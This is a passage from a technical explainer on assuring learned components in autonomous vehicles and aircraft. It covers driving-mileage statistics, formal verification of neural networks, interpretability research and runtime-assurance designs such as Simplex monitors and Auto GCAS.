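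Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, human driving over 271.3 million miles would lead to about three deaths. If none of the three crashes in the table's top row was fatal, a rough calculation shows with 95% confidence only that Waymo's rate is below 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is about the human death rate. If all three were fatal, the true rate could be as high as 2.9. The steep fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but this assumes that deaths fall when serious injuries do.

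Waymo's total mileage grew by about 100 million miles in six months, to 170.7 million at the end of 2025. At that pace, reaching 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, though far fewer miles would be enough if the cars turn out to be much more than 20% safer.

All these figures describe a complete service, including its sensors, its learned and hand-written software, and the remote staff a car can contact for help. They do not include a failure rate for a pedestrian detector by itself. They also become available after the cars have started carrying passengers. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether to release software and uses the crash data as a later check.

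### New software and new cities

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Waymo's mileage data combine many versions. Waymo argues that road-safety researchers routinely pool different makers' emergency-braking systems to judge the technology as a whole, and that dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics. This is a fair defence of using the data to calculate a past average, but that average provides little evidence about the next release.

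Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. A reviewer can trace which requirements a change to hand-written code affects, but retraining can change every weight in a network at once.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a car must drive after an update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough under the assumptions described earlier. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% another 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version's 69 million because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the old version. At Waymo's pace in 2026, 19 million miles take about five weeks and 170 million about ten months. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves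 to a new city.

A maker can limit the risk by releasing new software in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to start with a small fleet and use each failure-free period as evidence for expanding it.

### Rare situations

Suppose a detector always misses a person in one unusual situation that comes up once in a billion miles on average, and the person dies each time. A fleet that drives 271 million miles has a 76% chance of never encountering that situation. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so if every car had this detector, about 3,000 people a year would die this way.

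The overall death rate in a mileage test counts such cases in proportion, as long as each situation comes up as often in use as it did in the test. About 32,000 people a year were dying on US roads when Kalra and Paddock wrote, so a detector with no other fault would still prevent most deaths. But Waymo's cities get little snow, its comparison leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) observe that its cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how safely its cars would drive through a blizzard on a country road.

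Easy conditions can also last a long time, allowing even an unreliable component to operate for a very long time without failing. Salako and Muhammad calculated that if an assessor allows for this, failure-free operation at first raises the confidence that the assessor can safely claim, but eventually lowers it.

Testers can create rare situations on a track or in a simulator, then weight each result by how often the situation occurs on the road. They need to know those frequencies to do this, and they can't include a situation that nobody has thought of.

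### Simulated miles

By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, over 36 times Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator, and the program that judges whether each result is correct, can be trusted. If the simulated children never crouch, no number of simulated miles will reveal that the detector misses crouching children. A cautious assessor who puts the chance of such a flaw at 10% can claim at most 90% confidence from simulation, however long it runs.

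Makers can check a simulator by recreating recorded drives and comparing the results. This gets harder once the simulated car does something the real one did not, because someone has to model how other drivers would have reacted. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are more direct evidence about deaths than the miles driven so far, but they depend on the models of other people's behaviour.

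Simulation can still reduce the number of road miles needed. In Zhao and colleagues' method, it can support the initial belief, which road driving then tests. UN rules for automated vehicles also combine simulation with track and road tests.

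## What can be proved or explained about the inside of a neural network?

Researchers can prove some things about a trained network for every input in a stated set, even though nobody can match its weights to requirements. A test drive can miss a situation that comes up once in a billion miles, but a proof covers that situation if it is in the set.

A network property has the following form, where f is the network:

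for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y

The engineer chooses a set of inputs, X, and a set of permitted outputs, Y. For a network that steers a drone, X might contain every situation in which the nearest aircraft is more than 10 kilometres away, and Y every turn slower than 1.5 degrees per second. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It stops when it finds one, proves that none exists or runs out of time.

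### A network with two units

A unit that turns a negative sum into zero and leaves any other sum alone is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Take a network with two of them,

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the requirement is that y is never positive.

The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity could have. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. Subtracting the second ReLU from the first puts y between −2 and 1, which is true but too loose to prove the requirement. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that the two units share their inputs. In fact, y cannot reach 1, because the difference would have to be 1, which happens only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while the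 sum would have to be 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0.

Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ solves the problem. The second ReLU needs no split because its input, x₁ + x₂, is never negative. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU equals x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is zero and y = −(x₁ + x₂). Neither expression can be positive, so y ≤ 0 for every input.

A verifier can compromise between the two methods. For z between −1 and 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 never drops below ReLU(z), so replacing the first ReLU with this line gives y ≤ 1/2 − x₁/2 − 3x₂/2, which is at most 1/2. Alternatively, the verifier can divide the square of possible inputs into smaller squares and use interval arithmetic on each. Squares with sides of length h give y ≤ h, so smaller squares give a tighter bound, but it never reaches 0.

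| Method | Work | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 pass | 1 |
| Straight line in place of the first ReLU | 1 pass, carrying formulas | 0.5 |
| Interval arithmetic on small squares | 100 passes | 0.1 |
| Splitting on the sign | 2 cases | 0 |

Splitting takes little computation here, but n units whose sign is undecided can produce 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Cutting each input into ten slices produces 100 boxes for two inputs and 100,000 for five, and is impractical for a photograph. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Good verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute, which settle the sign of many units, and split only on units that still matter. Each split tightens the bounds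 on the remaining units but takes more time.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

For years the standard test case has been ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers worried that its table of advice, at more than 2 gigabytes, was too large for certified aircraft computers, so they tried replacing it with 45 small networks that fit into 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

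Each network has 300 ReLUs, while specialised verifiers at the time could handle only 10 to 20. Katz and colleagues adapted the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Their program, Reluplex, lets some units temporarily violate the ReLU rule and repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into separate cases for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Once it had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the units' values often determined which case applied to each of the others.

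Reluplex checked ten properties, four of them on most of the networks and six on a single network each, for a total of 171 combinations of property and network. It proved that the property held in 130 of them, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The 166 checks it finished took about ten days of computing.

All but one of the counterexamples concerned the same property, which was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. In 35 networks, it could get the worst score. Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and an aircraft that is already turning may be told to keep turning. The verifier had correctly found violations of a requirement that was itself mistaken.

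By 2026 ACAS Xu had become an easy test. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, verifiers work on instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The limit was 116 seconds per instance, so the whole set took each of these tools at most six hours.

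The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances (94%) by combining linear bounds with splitting on a graphics processor. Its results on some sets of instances show that progress has been uneven.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Right advice in a given region | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Sensible estimate of remaining life | 45 | 17 | 0 |
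| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by up to 1 step in 255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same sign if each pixel changes by up to 1–15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

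A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every instance for the largest network but left more than a third unsolved for transformers nearly two thousand times smaller, which use more complicated arithmetic than ReLUs. For the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties. The set closest to the example car's pedestrian detector uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a popular object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner proved in 66 of 72 cases that the network would still find the object after small pixel changes.

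The people who propose the instances choose them to be hard but not impossible, and some throw out those that a simple method can solve, so the 94% does not measure the share of useful properties that a verifier can settle.

Developers can also train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps in each pixel's colour values on a scale of 0 to 255, classifies 84% correctly, and a verifier can prove that no such change would make it wrong on 66%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures drop to 57% and 35%, a loss that a car maker would be unlikely to accept in a pedestrian detector.

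### Who checks the verifier?

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. At VNN-COMP, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer. A tool called Agate had 955, largely because a late bug garbled its counterexamples.

Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real, but a wrong proof is harder to catch. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. The designers of that set had already removed most instances with known counterexamples. ACT may have been right on all 200, but the competition has no way to check, and the organisers marked ten of its answers on other sets as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues would eventually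 like every verifier to produce a proof that another program can check, as theorem provers for conventional software already do.

Such proofs would also make it matter less who wrote the verifier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent write Vibecheck, which took second place, over two months. It solved 3,108 instances, and the organisers found no wrong answers.

Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers model a network with exact arithmetic, while the chip running it rounds its calculations. Reluplex rounded its own calculations to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee protection against rounding errors.

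### Proofs about a controller in motion

The properties in the table concern a single pass through a network. A controller acts many times a second, and each action changes its next input. A steering network could keep every turn below the limit and still steer the vehicle into a wall over several turns.

To rule this out, engineers can look for a certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the machine. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for the kind that proves safety, called a barrier function:

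1. B ≥ 0 in every state where the machine may start.
2. B < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B ≥ 0, the rate of change of B is at least −α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition allows B to fall while it is large but not once it has reached zero. If the machine starts with B ≥ 0, B therefore never becomes negative. Since B is negative in every unsafe state, the machine never enters one.

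For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, B can be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. At distance d and speed v, with a maximum deceleration of a, this is B = d − v²/(2a). A car that reaches the obstacle while still moving has a negative B, as the second condition requires. If the controller brakes with deceleration u, B changes at a rate of −v(1 − u/a). With α(B) equal to B per second, the third condition becomes

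v(1 − u/a) ≤ B

On a wet road, where a is about 4 m/s², a car travelling at 40 km/h and 20 metres from the obstacle has 4.6 metres to spare, so the controller must brake at 2.4 m/s² or harder. If there is no distance to spare, it must brake fully.

A proof that a car will stop in time doesn't have to depend on how its controller works. If a verifier shows that a neural network brakes at least as hard as required for every distance and speed in a specified set, the proof holds for that set even though nobody can interpret the network.

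For more complicated machines, nobody can guess a suitable B, so engineers train a second network to serve as the certificate. A learning program produces a controller and a certificate, and a verifier searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. Any such state goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no such state or time runs out. The result can be a valid proof in which both the controller and the certificate are black boxes.

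The computation needed for a check rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe the machine's state. A simple check on a grid with 100 points per quantity needs 10,000 points for two quantities and a trillion for six. VNN-COMP 2026 included certificates for control tasks with two to six quantities, and three tools settled all 12 instances, finding a flaw in six. A car surrounded by ten other road users has more than 40 quantities, counting two for each road user's position and two for its velocity. Henzinger and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation. It runs during operation and covers only the states the machine could reach in the next few moments.

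Every such proof also assumes that the equations of motion are right. On ice, where the deceleration a might be 1 m/s², the car in the example needs 62 metres to stop, so the certificate calculated for a wet road does not apply.

### No formula for a pedestrian

An engineer can write "stay below this turn rate" as |f(x)| < 1.5 for every x in a given range of distances, angles and speeds. The corresponding requirement for the pedestrian detector is to report a pedestrian for every image that shows one. The output set Y is easy to define, but the input set X must contain exactly the images that show a pedestrian, and nobody can describe that set in terms of pixels.

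In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) trace the specification problem to a mismatch between safety requirements, which concern objects, their positions and their movements, and the network's input, which consists of pixels. They add that a proved property gives practical assurance only if someone connects it to what the whole system must do.

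Researchers usually settle for proving robustness. They take one photograph with a known pedestrian and prove that the detector still detects the person if every pixel changes by up to one shade. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, the proof covers up to 3^10,000 images, or about 10^4,771, far more than any test could cover. But all of these images look like the same photograph. If the person takes a step to the left, many pixels change by much more than one shade, so the proof doesn't apply to the new image. And if the detector missed the person in the original photograph, a robustness proof would only show that it misses the person in all the variants too.

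Other image sets are closer to road conditions. In one group of VNN-COMP instances, a camera moves while a network classifies objects in a room. The winner solved 99 of the 100 instances, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to draw the images. In another VNN-COMP set, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance ahead. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The requirement that this estimate stay close to the distance given to the generator can now be written as a formula, and the winner solved 20 of the 21 instances. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw. If the generator never learned to draw a lorry lying on its side, the proof does not cover that case, and someone has to discover the omission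 by other means.

Zheng and colleagues would rather limit the proof to what the system does after perception. In their design, perception produces an explicit list of objects with positions and stated uncertainties, and engineers verify how the rest of the system uses it. For the example car, they could prove that it stops for every pedestrian on the list as long as each position is correct to within half a metre. They would still have to test whether the detector puts every pedestrian on the list.

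### Readable models or tested ones

If nobody can state formally what the detector must do, an engineer might still look inside it and judge whether it works sensibly. Researchers disagree about how useful such an inspection is.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that developers should build models people can understand rather than add explanations to black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be as complicated as the black box, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it matches 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

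Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program with secret workings that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. She found that a few rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted this about as accurately. She concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth when the data consist of meaningful facts.

Pixels are not meaningful facts in that sense. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain each classification by showing similar parts of known pictures, such as a bird's head, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Her argument applies well to the example car's learned decision tree, but no readable model of comparable accuracy is available for the detector.

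In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London responded to demands for explanation by arguing that careful tests of accuracy for a specific use can matter more. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often abandoned treatments that were based on a convincing theory but failed in trials. London also argued that insisting on a readable but less accurate model could lead to more deaths.

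This argument is persuasive when errors are frequent enough to count. By the rule of three, a diagnostic program must diagnose about 300 patients without an error to show that its error rate is below 1%. Failures that happen once in a billion hours are too rare to measure this way, and they are the failures whose mechanism an engineer would most like to see.

### Do explanations match the network?

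An explanation is useful for this purpose only if it is faithful, meaning it describes what the network actually does. A common explanation for images is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. Some methods still produced nearly the same map, so their maps could not have shown what the network had learned. A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second model trained to break a network's activity down into readable features. The usual scores for these features can also look good when the original network's weights are random.

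Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the individual parts of a network do and how they combine. An early obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not natural units for people to understand.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He also retrained the image classifier that had contained the cat-and-car neuron, using an improved design, and found that people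 could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons.

Cammarata himself warns against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on the weakest activation counted and on what is treated as a single job. Two other papers support part of his case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by Cammarata's colleagues, describes neurons as predictable and sparse, meaning that few matter at any one time.

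Its figures on sparsity come from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. Larger models used a smaller share of their neurons for each word or part of a word. In one family, the share fell from 38% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Following a larger model's work therefore means reading more neurons, even if each one is clear.

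Automatic descriptions of neurons can also omit what a neuron does or list unrelated functions for it. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John", whether the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The standard automatic description of when this neuron is active does not mention John. Cammarata's own tool reported unrelated functions for a neuron related to the *Titanic*. The neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool had considered only the preceding words.

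Some of the field's largest teams have adopted less ambitious goals. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as diagnosing why a model misbehaved and building monitors that read its internal activity. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

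These teams study language models. A pedestrian detector is smaller and does a narrower job, so it may well be easier to explain fully. But if nobody understood 2–4% of the neuron halves in a network with a million neurons, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 parts, and a fatal error could involve any of them.

### From a neuron to a requirement

Suppose researchers accurately labelled every neuron in the pedestrian detector and found one that responds to the wheels of pushchairs. That neuron would probably help the detector find small children, and might also help it recognise bicycles and shopping trolleys. An engineer would understand the neuron but still couldn't trace it to a requirement, so a reviewer would have nothing to check it against.

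Tracing a behaviour back to the neurons that produce it is no easier. To detect the child who steps out from behind a parked van, the detector might use several hundred neurons that respond to legs, shadows, coats and the edges of vans. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons in a language model to make it get a single fact wrong. A list of the neurons involved does not show that together they are enough to detect every such child.

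Labels can still help engineers find requirements they had overlooked. If the neurons that respond to pedestrians rely on the stripes of a zebra crossing, an engineer can require the detector to find people away from crossings, and collect pictures of such people to test it. A test team that had not thought of this might have photographed people only on crossings. After the engineer retrains the network on the new pictures, however, someone has to label the neurons again.

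## How can a simple checked component limit what a learned one does?

Nobody can prove that a pedestrian detector finds every pedestrian, or drive far enough before release to show it by counting failures. Engineers can instead use runtime assurance, which accepts that a learned component will sometimes be wrong and adds a simpler component to keep its errors from causing a crash. The simpler component needs full requirements, tests and proofs, but the learned one can stay a black box.

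The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha made the general case for it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). For example, suppose a system has a fast sorting program that nobody has verified and a slow one that somebody has proved correct. The system runs the fast program, then checks that the result is in order and contains the same items as before. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the system sorts the original list with the slow program, so the final list is right whatever the fast program does.

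A system can check a sorted list after the sorting is done, because a badly sorted list does no harm until someone uses it. But a car can't undo an action, so the system has to check the action before the car takes it.

### Switching to the brakes in time

Besides the learned controller, a Simplex car has a runtime monitor and a fallback controller, which in the simplest case just brakes in a straight line. Several times a second, the car goes through these steps:

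1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as carrying on at the same speed.
2. The monitor predicts where the car will be at the next check if it takes that action.
3. If the fallback controller could still stop the car safely from there, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If not, the monitor discards the action and puts the fallback controller in charge.
5. Once the car is well clear of danger, the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

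Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it at 6 m/s². It covers 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 43.3 metres to stop.

If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it has to act before the free distance falls below about 45.3 metres, which is the 43.3 metres the car needs plus the 2 metres it travels between checks. That figure assumes constant speed. If the learned controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check, the car could reach 20.3 m/s, and the threshold rises to 46.5 metres.

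A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the car safe from there. The design is safe as long as the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only in recoverable states, a condition called the design's invariant. The car starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor either confirms that the next state will also be recoverable or hands over to the fallback controller while the current state still is. An engineer can repeat this argument from check to check to show that the car never leaves the recoverable states.

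The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it holds whether the controller is a neural network or a random-number generator. It does assume that the brakes work, that the distance measurement and equations of motion are accurate, and that the monitor's own code is correct. If any of these assumptions is false, the guarantee fails.

Engineers must also be able to specify which states are recoverable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ask whether there is a region of states that is safe, large enough for the system to do its job, and easier to check than the learned component. One inequality describes this region for stopping before an obstacle, but nobody has a comparable formula for driving considerately past a school.

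Monitors differ in what they watch. The braking monitor compares the controller's behaviour with a limit. Others watch the surroundings for conditions in which the learned component is known to perform badly, such as heavy rain, or watch the inside of the network for unusual activity. These other monitors can give useful warnings, but a warning that the network is in unfamiliar conditions doesn't establish that the car can still stop.

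### Handing back control

If the monitor returned control as soon as the free distance rose above 45.3 metres, the car might switch between its two controllers several times a second. Engineers therefore set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. In the example, the monitor might return control only when the car has 60 metres of free road.

A poor rule for returning control can make a safe vehicle nearly useless. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a golf cart that used a neural network to recognise people and vehicles. Its distance readings varied so much that it sometimes braked for an object at a safe distance, and a single braking signal always brought it to a complete stop before it could accelerate again.

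They proposed that the cart should react only after several braking signals in a row. This reduces false alarms but delays braking, and the threshold has to allow for the delay. If the car at 20 m/s waited for a third signal, it would travel 4 metres further before braking, so its monitor would have to start counting at 49.3 metres instead of 45.3.

### Correcting an action instead of discarding it

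Switching is abrupt because the learned controller goes from full control to none between one check and the next. A safety filter instead changes the learned controller's proposed action only as much as safety requires.

Many filters use a control barrier function. For the braking car, this can be the barrier function B from the previous section, the distance left over after an emergency stop. If u′ is the action that the learned controller proposes, the filter chooses the action u that

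minimises (u − u′)², subject to dB/dt ≥ −α(B)

The inequality is the third condition for a barrier function, and it limits how fast the car may use up its spare distance.

For simplicity, this example ignores the half-second delay and sets α(B) to B per second. For a car travelling at 20 m/s whose brakes can deliver 6 m/s², the filter requires a deceleration of at least 6(1 − B/20) m/s². If this value is negative, the car may accelerate. The table compares this filter with a Simplex monitor for an obstacle that appears at various distances.

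| Free distance | Spare distance B | What the filter requires | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | Accelerate by no more than 2 m/s² | Nothing |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | Don't accelerate | Nothing |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | Brake at 3 m/s² or harder | Nothing |
| 34 m | 0.7 m | Brake at 5.8 m/s² or harder | Brakes fully |

If the learned controller proposes braking at 1 m/s² with 43.3 metres left, the filter raises the braking to 3 m/s², but it would leave a proposal of 4 m/s² unchanged. The ride is smoother than with the switch, but the filter starts to restrict the learned controller almost 20 metres earlier. If α(B) were twice B per second, the filter would first block acceleration at 43.3 metres instead of 53.3.

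*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of filters. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and brakes. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited power is still an open problem. Two constraints can also conflict. If the obstacle ahead requires braking at 3 m/s² and a lorry close behind allows no more than 2 m/s², the filter has no permitted action.

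They also point out that the filter's calculation may not finish in time. When the equations of motion are linear in the action, the filter solves a standard type of problem that computers handle quickly. Otherwise, it is hard to guarantee an answer before the next action is due. On a small robot with a slow processor, these are good reasons to prefer switching, but the braking car's whole filter is one line of arithmetic.

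Shielding applies the same idea to a controller that picks from a short list of actions. For example, a warehouse robot might move along a row of floor tiles and be able to change its speed by at most one tile per step. It is moving at two tiles per step, with five free tiles before a wall. If it speeds up to three, it will cover 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 tiles before it can stop, so the shield removes "speed up" from the list. Holding its speed would take only 2 + 1 = 3 tiles, so the learned controller may still do that or slow down. Engineers can calculate the permitted actions for every speed and distance in advance and store them in a table.

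A system can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback controller more weight as danger approaches. This makes the motion smoother, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other. If the learned controller steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight into it.

### An F-16 with an unconscious pilot

The most impressive record for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. Fighter pilots sometimes faint in hard turns or lose track of where the ground is, and flying into the ground used to account for about three quarters of pilot deaths in the F-16. The US Air Force began to equip its F-16s with Auto GCAS in 2014.

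The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system takes the controls and performs the manoeuvre. The calculation is the same as for the car. An aircraft diving at 50 degrees and 250 m/s that needs one second to roll upright loses roughly 750 metres before it levels out, so a pilot who is 2,000 metres above the ground can keep diving.

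Auto GCAS's designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions". Collision avoidance comes last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering with low flying. Auto GCAS therefore waits until a conscious pilot would already have pulled up.

By the early 2020s, Auto GCAS had saved more than ten pilots. In one case, which the Air Force made public in 2016, a student fainted in a turn and the aircraft dived at more than 600 knots until the system pulled it up. These rescues show that a simple monitor with one fixed manoeuvre can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify, although they don't give a failure rate. Auto GCAS has an advantage over any car, because mountains don't move and the monitor can locate them from a map without a detector.

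ASTM International, a US-based standards body, describes this kind of architecture in its standard practice F3269. The first version, from 2017, covered drones, and the 2021 version extended it to aircraft in general. The standard applies to any "complex function", learned or not, that conventional methods can't adequately verify. The developer surrounds this function with a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch between them. These surrounding parts must meet the assurance level the aircraft requires, so that the complex function doesn't have to.

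### Keeping the learned component out of the monitor's memory

The invariant is not guaranteed if the learned component can disable or delay the monitor. If both run on one computer, a bug in the neural network's software could overwrite the monitor's threshold of 45.3 metres with zero, and the monitor would then never intervene. The network's software could also keep the processor so busy that a check due after 0.1 seconds runs after 0.5. By then the car would have travelled 10 metres instead of 2.

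Memory partitioning prevents the learned component from overwriting the monitor's memory. The processor's hardware gives each program its own area of memory and blocks writes outside it. Time partitioning reserves fixed time slots or a whole processor core for the monitor, so the learned component can't keep it from running. Programs on separate cores may still compete for the same cache and memory connection, so a careful design divides these up too. Safety engineers use the term "freedom from interference" when a fault in one component can't make another fail.

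Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system on a single chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into separate virtual ones, gave the neural network three processor cores, 2 gigabytes of memory and an ordinary Linux system. The monitor and fallback controller got one core, 256 megabytes and a small operating system with predictable timing. The network had no access to the sensors or the motor. It could only read measurements from one shared area of memory and write its proposed command to another. The monitor treated a late or missing command as a fault. This check matters even when all the network's commands are correct, because a neural network's running time can vary a lot.

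The hypervisor must be trustworthy, which is one use for the proved kernels described earlier. Engineers have used seL4 to separate trusted from untrusted software on drones. DO-178C allows programs of different levels to share a computer if the partitioning meets the highest of those levels.

Separating a learned component from a checked one can reduce the evidence that the learned one needs. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and uses "QM", for quality management, where ordinary good practice is enough. Developers may divide a level D requirement between two independent components as C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Each component must be able to fulfil the original requirement alone. A learned planner could therefore be rated QM for avoiding collisions if an independent emergency brake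 meets level D. This doesn't reduce the total evidence needed, because nearly all of it is now needed for the brake.

Two components that cannot interfere with each other can still fail together if they share a power supply or a camera, so separation alone does not make them independent. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs also share failures, perhaps because the same parts of a task are hard for everyone. In the experiments that Bloomfield and colleagues review, adding a second, different program typically made a joint failure 10 to 100 times less likely than a failure of one program. At that rate, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent.

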